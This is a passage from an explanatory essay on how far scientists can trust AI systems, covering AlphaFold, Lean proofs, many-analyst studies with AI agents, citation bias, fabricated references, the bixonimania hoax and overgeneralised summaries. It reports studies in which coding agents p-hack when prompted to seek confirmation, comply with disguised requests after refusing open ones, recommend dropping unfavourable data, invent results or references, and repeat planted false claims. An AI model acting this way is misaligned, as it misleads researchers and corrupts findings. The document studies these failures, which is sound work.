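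The reliabilist has a strong argument for trusting AlphaFold's prediction of a protein structure that no experiment has checked. AlphaFold predicted structures accurately in blind tests, in which the organisers withheld the experimental structures until the teams had submitted their predictions. According to Durán, it can be accurate to the level of atoms even where no similar structure is known. Its record can therefore support a prediction for a new protein that doesn't look like the earlier ones, provided it resembles them in whatever respects the system depends on. The record is weaker evidence for a protein that changes shape when another molecule binds to it, because an experimental structure usually captures only one shape.

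### A proof that no one has read

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the best known, a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote the proof, so even a completely opaque search for the proof does not weaken the result.

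A formal proof may still be far too long for anyone to read, and premise 1 of the sceptical argument, taken strictly, would then rule it out. Mathematicians who accept such a proof are relying on the kernel. This is also reliabilism, but applied to a program short enough for experts to inspect rather than to a vast neural network. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which resembles establishing Sullivan's link. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula can express a different claim. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof.

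Suppose a company releases hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by its model, and only some include Lean proofs. For the others, a mathematician has to read the argument as she would a colleague's, or trust the model's track record. The manuscripts with Lean proofs would be part of that record, but they would be a poor guide to the rest if the company had formalised the easier proofs first.

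### When nobody can check the answer

That problem is more serious where no one can check anything. In the school study, one pupil in six stopped answering the questionnaire, and an LLM could fill in the missing scores. Nobody can examine why the LLM produced a particular score, and no evidence links its answers to these pupils' moods. Duede's approach applies only if the team treats the scores as hints, for instance to decide which families to telephone first. Only the reliabilist might let the team use them as data, if the LLM has a good enough record.

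The team could build such a record by hiding the scores of pupils who did answer and asking the LLM to predict them. Suppose it comes within two points for 95% of them. Let $s$ be the share of the missing pupils who resemble the tested ones in every way that matters, and $b$ the LLM's unknown accuracy on the others. Then

$$\text{accuracy on the missing pupils} = 0.95s + b(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 60%, the result could be anything from 57% to 97%, depending on $b$. The team doesn't know $s$ either, and has reason to fear it is low, since these pupils may have stopped answering because they were unhappy. If a sixth of the pupils at an early-start school are missing and the LLM scores each of them six points too low for mood problems, the school's average will be one point too low, while the team's estimate of the entire effect was only 1.5 points.

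Reliabilism is weakest when a system is used in conditions unlike those in which it proved reliable. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a *similar* one, other things being equal. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which produced accurate results for American patients. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Some of the mismatch may reflect differences in medical practice, but a Danish hospital could not have judged from the American record how much to trust the system. Similarly, Sullivan's melanoma network learned mostly from images of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.

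It is also hard to decide which past cases should count towards a system's track record. An LLM might do very well on statistics exams, fairly well on published datasets and badly on studies whose participants volunteered. Its choice of covariates for the school team belongs to all three groups, so the estimated chance that the choice is right depends on which group is used. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. If the provider updates the model, the old record may not apply at all.

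People can't always tell which cases are alike by looking for similarities, either. Scorzato describes adversarial examples, pairs of images that look identical to a person although a network classifies one correctly and the other wrongly, often with more than 99% confidence. He also points out that infinitely many models fit any body of past data, and some of them make opposite predictions about the next case. Choosing between them requires assumptions that the data can't supply. He concludes that scientists can't assess a model's reliability by statistics alone and must also be able to interpret the model. Opacity therefore matters again for the reliabilist, who needs some idea of what a system responds to before deciding which cases are alike.

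Physicists have the same difficulty at the Large Hadron Collider. Creel reports that its detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, that algorithms discard all but 100 of them, and that some physicists were considering neural networks for this task. Physicists can study the collisions they keep, but a type of event that the network always rejected would never appear in the data. Saving a random sample of the rejects would reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. The school team could do better by persuading thirty of the missing pupils to answer after all. It could learn more about the LLM's errors from them than from a thousand further tests on pupils who never stopped, although the thirty who agree may not be typical either.

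### Why accurate prediction is not explanation

Even a system that is right about every new case may leave scientists ignorant of why. Suppose a survey of 100 pupils finds the following:

| | Low mood | Normal mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps too little | 30 | 20 |
| Sleeps enough | 10 | 40 |

A model that learns this table will predict low mood for 60% of the short sleepers and 20% of the others. Its predictions will be equally accurate whether lack of sleep lowers pupils' mood or low mood keeps them awake, but the effect of getting every pupil to sleep enough would differ. Statisticians write $P(\text{low} \mid \text{enough})$ for the rate of low mood among pupils who happen to sleep enough, and $P(\text{low} \mid do(\text{enough}))$ for the rate if every pupil were made to sleep enough. The first is 20% in either case. If lack of sleep is the cause and nothing else explains the pattern, the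 second is also 20%, and the number of pupils with low mood falls from 40 to 20. If low mood is the cause, the second is 40%, the same as the current rate. More surveys of this kind can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment that assigned start times at random might.

The table has this problem even though it is fully transparent, which supports Sullivan. A similar confusion seems to have affected Deep Patient. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly badly, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. For other diseases, the network may therefore have relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, which can predict an illness very well without causing it.

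Sullivan concludes that such a network can show how it is *possible* to predict a disease, and can suggest correlations to investigate, but can't explain why patients fall ill until other evidence supports the link. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, re-examines her account by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from a mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy is an extreme case, since it predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries while placing the Earth at the centre. AlphaFold's predictions are far better founded, but they also give a protein's final shape and not the steps by which it folds.

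Opacity does become an obstacle when a network succeeds through a pattern that nobody has noticed. The mathematicians who studied knots could formulate their conjecture only after finding out which three measurements mattered. If Deep Patient had found an early cause of schizophrenia in thousands of medical records, researchers would have to identify it before they could design a trial to test it.

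## Choosing the method: how an automated analyst can settle the result

The school team can read its agent's script, but the script contains only the analysis the agent ran. The team could have defended other analyses just as well, and some might have given a different answer.

### One dataset, 29 teams

The psychologist Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues published the best-known demonstration of this problem in 2018. They gave 29 research teams the same data on professional footballers and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of light-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

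The teams reached different answers because the data could be analysed in many ways. Defenders foul more often than goalkeepers, so each team had to decide whether to adjust for a player's position. The same referees and players also appear in the data many times, and there are several accepted ways to allow for that. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

Other fields have since run similar studies. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, cite one in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In another, 164 finance teams tested hypotheses about stock-market data, and their answers differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. That study took 343 researchers roughly 27 person-years, so scientists rarely find out how much another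 team's choices would have changed a result.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the method

A complete set of analytic choices is called a *specification*. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, separate two kinds of uncertainty about a result. Sampling uncertainty is how much the result would change if researchers drew new data and kept the specification. Analysis-space uncertainty is how much it would change if they kept the data and drew a new specification. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate and $s$ the specification, the two add up:

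$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_s[\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta \mid s)]}_{\text{average sampling variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s(\mathrm{E}[\hat\theta \mid s])}_{\text{variance between specifications}}$$

Take three of the school team's choices: how to handle the missing pupils, whether to adjust for family income, and whether to compare changes or final scores. With two options each, they make $2^3 = 8$ specifications. Suppose that, averaged over many samples of schools, they would estimate these reductions in the mood score:

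| Missing pupils | Family income | Comparing changes | Comparing final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | Not adjusted | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Estimated | Adjusted | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropped | Not adjusted | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Dropped | Adjusted | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The eight estimates average 1.4, and the variance between them is 0.49. If each specification has a standard error of 0.7, the sampling variance is also 0.49, and the total variance is 0.98. A confidence interval from a single specification therefore reflects only half of that total, and recruiting more schools would reduce only that half.

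The choice between comparing changes and comparing final scores accounts for 0.36 of the 0.49 variance between specifications. How the missing pupils are handled accounts for 0.09, and whether to adjust for family income accounts for 0.04. If the team's data matched the table exactly, all four comparisons of changes would be significant at the 5% level, but no comparison of final scores would be. The agent compared changes, dropped the missing pupils, adjusted for income and reported 1.5, so its choice to compare changes determined whether the team had a finding.

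In real data, the second term can be much larger than the first. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications for the immigration question that had all passed an AI model's methodological review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

The second term is also harder to measure because it depends on which specifications someone lists and how much weight each one gets, and there is no agreed way to decide either. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from AI agents' work fell outside the fixed list that researchers had prepared, and at least one of the unlisted decisions changed the conclusion. Some of the variance may also come from specifications that answer slightly different questions, as comparisons of changes and of final scores arguably do.

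### How a search produces false positives

Now suppose that the later start has no effect at all. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the eight specifications were independent tests, the chance that at least one came out significant would be

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

The eight analyses aren't independent, because they use the same pupils. If their results always rose and fell together, the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5%. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 16%. Correlation therefore lowers the risk, but a team that tries eight closely related analyses and reports the best one may still triple its rate of false positives.

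*P-hacking* is running analyses until one crosses the significance threshold and then reporting only that one. A team can also accidentally cause some of the same inflation in false positives if it looks at the data before picking the single analysis that seems to suit the data.

Until recently, the analyst's time limited how many specifications anyone could try. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, one agent fitted about 100 in roughly 15 minutes, for $1.68. A hundred independent tests would produce at least one false positive more than 99% of the time. Correlation between specifications lowers that figure, but a user who doesn't like the result can run another search for the same price.

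### Five thousand automated analyses

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the many-team experiment with AI agents in place of people. They used three datasets, the first of which was Silberzahn's football data. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents had to test whether the AI slowed the programmers down. The third was a long-running American election survey, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology.

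Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Fixing this quantity prevented the agents from disagreeing merely because they had answered different questions. Each agent then had up to an hour to write and run code, and chose how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which model to fit. It had to submit a report and say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

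Bertran and colleagues varied the underlying LLM and the prompt, using four LLMs, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five prompts, which they called personas. Another LLM audited the full transcript of every run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong quantity.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
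| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, with more insistence and an order not to mention it | 57% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. On the election survey, even the runs that passed differed in the direction of the effect they found. Agents given the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the negative prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was likely or unlikely made a modest difference.

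Even with the same persona, agents using different LLMs often reached different conclusions about the football data and the programming trial, though they agreed more closely on the election survey. A researcher who chooses an LLM for its price or convenience may therefore also be influencing the result.

The auditor is the weakest part of the study. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four LLMs doing the analyses, and it didn't consistently detect when an agent had mixed up which direction of effect would support the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues corrected those cases, fewer than 1% of the total, with a fixed rule. They acknowledge that there is no settled way to evaluate such auditors. Miao and colleagues provide better evidence that conflicting analyses can all be defensible, because they also used human reviewers. These reviewers, who had doctoral-level training in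 statistics, read summaries of 40 agent analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40, most reviewers found no major error. But the reviewers often disagreed, and the summaries were only as detailed as a typical paper, which may hide some mistakes.

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, found that agents frequently drew invalid conclusions from code that ran correctly, because the data violated the test's assumptions. Some of the spread among agents' results is therefore probably error. A competent statistician should be able to catch such errors, but even the most competent one cannot determine which of two defensible specifications is right.

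### The same prompt, repeated

Agents can produce different results even when the LLM and prompt stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six LLMs a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each LLM had to merge the yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's reappointment rate, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

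Cui and Alexander tried two ways of prompting and four settings of *temperature*, which controls how often an LLM picks a less probable next word. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 480 runs. Results varied between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero, where a user might expect the same answer each time.

The LLMs mostly ran the regression consistently, but they differed in how they prepared the data, where the instructions left gaps: how to sort records with the same date, what to do with missing department names, and which files to include. These small decisions produced distinct clusters of regression slopes, some positive and some negative. The school team's instructions to its agent probably have similar gaps, such as what to do with a pupil who changed schools in March.

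In this case, most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, and only a few would have led a reader to a different conclusion. The LLMs could not run their code and try again after an error, as agents normally can.

The reappointment rates are more worrying. When an LLM's figure differed from the human analyst's, it was almost always lower, which looks like systematic skew rather than random error. The skew could instead lie in the human analyst's choices, in which case the comparison with the LLMs would have exposed it.

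### When the user wants a particular result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which coding agents reanalysed four published studies that had found no effect. When asked outright for a significant result, the agents refused and called the request misconduct, but the same agents complied when the request came in a more respectable form.

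Something similar has happened in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from days with unfavourable results. Some users had noticed that leaving out a particular date would make the result significant, and had asked whether there was any valid reason to do so. The agent's operators now audit completed sessions for such requests.

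Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined where in an analysis the pressure takes effect. They had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test the immigration hypothesis 20 times under each of three prompts. One was neutral, one cast the agent as a researcher who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy, and one told it to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

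| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When Claude Code was told to select supporting results, its conclusions reversed, although its estimates barely changed. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support for the hypothesis, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. With the instruction to select supporting results, only eight did. Of the other twelve runs, at least ten concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Someone who checked only the coefficients would have found almost nothing wrong. Codex hardly changed its conclusions when given the same instruction, so a test of one agent is weak evidence about another.

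Miao and colleagues reached a different result on the same immigration question. They gave agents a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, then chose one of the 100 for its report. The gap between the two groups' final estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, which shows that the agents could produce a disagreement even when there was no relationship to find.

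The logs show that the gap arose after the first round, in which the two groups' results were nearly identical. Agents with pro-immigration personas then more often used measures of yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive effects, while those with anti-immigration personas preferred the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. A pro-immigration agent might attribute a negative estimate to differences between countries and add controls, whereas an anti-immigration agent accepted the same estimate as evidence. Both groups picked final specifications that favoured their side more than the average of those they had just tried.

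A stated belief mattered a lot in Miao's study but little in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. Miao's agents had to choose one estimate from a hundred, so a belief could influence which one they chose, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. This can't be the whole explanation, since Miao's groups had already drifted apart before the final choice. The studies also used different versions of the agents. Bertran and colleagues found only modest effects of belief, so Miao's result may depend on letting agents see their earlier results before they decide what to try next, over many rounds.

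Research on human analysts is also unsettled. The original analyses of the football and immigration studies found little connection between researchers' prior beliefs and their results, but a later reanalysis of the immigration data found that researchers with opposing views had chosen different specifications. People also report selectively. Miao and colleagues compared published human analyses with their agents' specifications and found that 40% of the significant human results fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range. They read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but about a fifth of the human specifications used methods the agents never tried, which could also make a result extreme.

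The usual defence against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis before they see the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect analyses that rely on LLMs. Running a hundred specifications costs $1.68, so a researcher who already has the data can try them all first and then register the one that gives the result they want.

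### The default that every user receives

A user can select a favourable answer only if the agent offers several. If a tool makes the same choice for everyone, users can't select among answers, but every result may still be wrong in the same direction, even if nobody has bad intentions.

Neuroscientists discovered such a case in 2016. Functional MRI scans measure activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Analysis software reports clusters of neighbouring voxels that are active together if the clusters are larger than chance would normally produce. Calculating that size requires an assumption about how quickly the similarity between two voxels fades with distance.

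Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this assumption in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as though the people had been performing a task. They did this for about three million random groups, using the three most popular software packages. Since there had been no task, about 5% of the analyses should have found an effect, but with some common settings up to 70% did.

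The similarity between voxels faded with distance more slowly than the software assumed, so large clusters arose by chance more often than expected. The problem was worst when researchers used a lenient threshold for counting a voxel as active, and the FSL package used one by default. Another package, AFNI, had contained a bug for 15 years. A laboratory that accepted its software's settings was unlikely to see them as a judgement about the brain.

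The first version of the paper questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, and newspapers repeated the number. That was roughly the size of the fMRI literature, much of which had used other methods or stricter thresholds. The authors corrected the figure to "a number of" studies, and Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 had used the most affected settings. Even those studies weren't necessarily wrong, since a real effect can also pass a test that is too lenient.

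AI agents also have defaults, though undocumented ones. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents study ten years of trading in a large American stock fund, using six hypotheses modelled on those of the finance teams. The agents disagreed about a lot, but all 150 chose a regression that fits a trend line. No agent used relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of the human teams had. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged the trend line.

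Other defaults depended on the LLM. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, which captures how well one price movement predicts the next, while every agent running on Claude Opus used the variance ratio. For a hypothesis about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by nearly 5%. Both can be true, because each share became more expensive. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. A Codex user would therefore almost certainly have been told that volume fell, with no sign that measuring it in dollars would have shown growth.

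Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code fitted about three times as many models per run as Codex or the human teams, and that its models differed from one another about as much as the human ones did. Codex's models were much more alike. But in its main analysis, Claude Code usually entered the number of immigrants in a country and the number of new arrivals together, which none of the 342 human models examined did. An agent can therefore try many different models and still usually make one particular choice the same way.

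Agreement among agents can also come from copying. Gao and Xiao had their agents revise their work in response to AI-written reviews, and 42% changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed nearly the same. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. For the efficiency hypothesis, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since the agents gave no analytical reason for switching.

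Running an agent repeatedly shows how much its results vary, but it can't reveal a choice that the agent makes the same way every time. Suppose every agent available to the school team compares final scores. The variance between specifications falls from 0.49 to 0.13, and the results look consistent, averaging 0.8 points. If the later start really lowers the mood score by 2 points, every team that relies on these agents will underestimate the effect by 1.2 points on average.

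## Reading and labelling evidence: summaries, citations and coded data

Before the school team runs any regression, it has to find out what earlier studies showed and turn thousands of diary entries into numbers. If it hands this work to an LLM, the evidence may contain errors before the analysis starts, and the team could miss them even after comparing all eight of its specifications.

### Which papers a model suggests

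Suppose the team asks an LLM for ten useful papers on school hours. If the LLM can't search the web, its suggestions come from its training text, which mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Andres Algaba and colleagues tested whether LLMs favour well-known work when suggesting references. They took papers from leading AI conferences, hid which works the papers cited, and asked LLMs to suggest the missing references. The suggestions resembled the original references but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. This difference remained after they allowed for the papers' age, venue, number of authors and title length. The study covered only AI papers, and the LLMs had no search tool. With one, the bias would also depend on how the search engine ranks its results.

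Highly cited papers are often the right ones to read, so the tilt towards them is harmful only if they differ from the rest. They differ in at least one way. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx et al., 2017) found that papers with positive results attract more citations. If ten famous studies of school hours found an average benefit of 3 points and twenty obscure ones found an average of 1, the average of all thirty would be about 1.7. A reading list of eight famous studies and two obscure ones would suggest 2.6. A team that planned its study to detect 2.6 points would need about 2.4 times as many schools to have the same chance of detecting 1.7.

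The tilt toward famous papers can also narrow the range of work that gets cited, because each new citation makes a famous paper easier to find. But researchers choose which of an LLM's suggestions to cite, and those who adopt LLMs seem, if anything, to cite more diverse work.

### References that don't exist

An LLM may also cite a paper that does not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in open-access biomedical papers. These references had plausible titles and real-sounding names, but their identifiers led to unrelated papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

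The same researchers asked 26 LLMs to supply references for biomedical passages, because an audit of published papers can't show which models invent references or how often. They checked whether each paper existed and whether the model gave its details correctly. Citing a real paper with the wrong year causes much less trouble than inventing one.

Invented references can cause epistemic bias as well as clutter. An LLM that needs a reference for a sentence will usually produce a title that fits it, so the claim appears to have support that it lacks. These references are easy to catch, though, because anyone can look up an identifier.

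### A disease that someone made up

Looking up a paper's identifier doesn't help if the paper exists but its contents are false. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented *bixonimania*, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how information on the web ends up in an LLM's answers, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

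The team published two blog posts and two preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Anyone who opened the preprints should have noticed something wrong. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", his university does not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section states that the whole paper, including its fifty participants, was made up.

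Chatbots soon repeated the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on *Nature*'s original report, Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Since training a model takes months, these early answers probably came from live web searches. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

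The claim then entered a journal when Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) cited one of the fake preprints in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. They examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. They also described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. None of their measurements depended on this claim, but it offered an apparent cause for the correlation with screen time. The paper doesn't show whether an LLM suggested the reference or they found it in an ordinary search and cited it without reading it closely.

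Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease bixonimania as real. This is plausible, but she gave no measurements. Futurism reports that the journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. By then, *Nature* had received an answer from ChatGPT that the disease was probably made up and, a few days later, another that it was real.

It was easy to mislead an LLM about bixonimania because nobody had used the word before, so no genuine research contradicted the fake papers. A false claim about aspirin would have to compete with thousands of real studies. The episode shows that false evidence can spread this way, but not how often it does.

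### Summaries that are broader than the paper

Even when a paper is real and relevant, a summary can misstate its findings. Suppose the school team reports that, in the forty schools it studied, mood problems were 1.5 points lower where lessons started at nine. An LLM might shorten this to "later school starts improve teenagers' mood". The new sentence omits the size of the difference, extends the result to teenagers in general and claims that later starts caused the difference.

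Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such sentences generics.
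- It used the present tense, where a past-tense sentence would have described only the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

They counted how many of 100 medical journal abstracts, and how many LLM summaries of them, contained at least one such conclusion. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the original abstracts. The table gives the figures for six of the LLMs, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

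| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chat interfaces don't offer the setting.

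People also exaggerate findings, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts'. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the LLM summaries did, a little over twice as many. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more than they did.

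Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted hardly matter. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats, and they counted a summary as too broad because it said coffee "does not" increase them. Other changes could affect treatment. A trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as effective and safe for them. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, which is the right test for a summary, and didn't judge whether the claims were true.

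Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, but the last tests took place in March 2025, and researchers now use different models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) investigated one possible cause with models that included DeepSeek-V3.1. The LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than either laypeople or experts did. If an LLM rates "X improves Y" as well supported, it may be more likely to use that wording in its summaries. The finding is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often current models overgeneralise in summaries.

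None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that "LLMs overgeneralise". *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in the AI evaluation literature extend a finding about particular models to AI in general.

### Automated systematic reviews

In a systematic review, reviewers look for every study that meets criteria set in advance, usually screening thousands of abstracts. They then extract the results and often pool them in a meta-analysis. This can take months, which makes automation attractive.

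Overall accuracy is a poor measure of screening. If 50 of 5,000 abstracts are relevant, a program that rejects everything is 99% accurate but finds none of the relevant studies. The two figures that matter are *sensitivity*, the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps, and *specificity*, the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects.

In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues measured both for otto-SR, an LLM system they built. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which two people screen each study.

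| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant studies kept, of 50 | Irrelevant studies kept, of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | about 48 | about 104 |
| Two people | 81.7% | 98.1% | about 41 | about 94 |

The last two columns apply the measured rates to the example of 5,000 abstracts. The system was also better at extracting data, with 93.1% accuracy against 79.7%. When Cao and colleagues used it to redo and update twelve reviews from the Cochrane Library, it wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two that the original reviewers had probably missed. In three of the twelve, the new analysis changed whether a result was statistically significant.

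These are the developers' own results, and the size of the advantage depends on the human baseline. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), pairs of reviewers missed 3%, about the same as otto-SR. The trial used different abstracts from those otto-SR screened, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an LLM can do about as well as two reviewers and better than one.

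A system that misses few studies can still bias a review, depending on which ones it misses. Losing two studies out of fifty at random rarely changes the average much. But if the system tends to reject studies that describe school hours in unusual terms, and those come mostly from countries where later starts didn't help, the review will overestimate the benefit. A team can check for this by reading a random sample of the rejected abstracts, but the sample would have to be large because relevant studies are so rare.

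Bhaumik (2025), in *On the ethical and moral dimensions of using artificial intelligence*, accepts that using AI only to find studies, with a researcher involved, avoids many of the risks and saves a lot of work. But he argues that reviewers also learn from the studies they exclude, and he shares Lin and Sohail's worry about trainees. He is also concerned that AI systems reinforce the concepts of whichever research tradition dominates their training data. He questions the premise of automation, that slow reviews are the main reason policymakers don't use evidence, and considers existing guidance for reviews that use AI too close to industry self-regulation. His article is an essay and contains no measurements.

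### How wrong labels change a comparison

The school team's diaries become data only after someone labels each entry. Call the early-start schools group A and the late-start schools group B. Suppose that 30% of A's entries and 20% of B's really show low mood, a gap of 10 percentage points. An LLM labels them, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both groups. If $\pi$ is the true rate, the rate that the team observes is

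$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

In group A, the LLM correctly flags 27% of all entries as low mood and wrongly flags another 7%, for a total of 34%. In group B, the figures are 18% and 8%, for a total of 26%. The measured gap is therefore 8 points, while the true gap is 10. When error rates are the same in both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. Unless the labels are worse than guesses, such errors can hide a difference but can't create or reverse one.

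Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous. Pupils who start at nine might often write "stayed in bed till eight", and an LLM could mistake this for a sign of low mood, which would lower its specificity in group B only.

| Labels | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.90 in both groups | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
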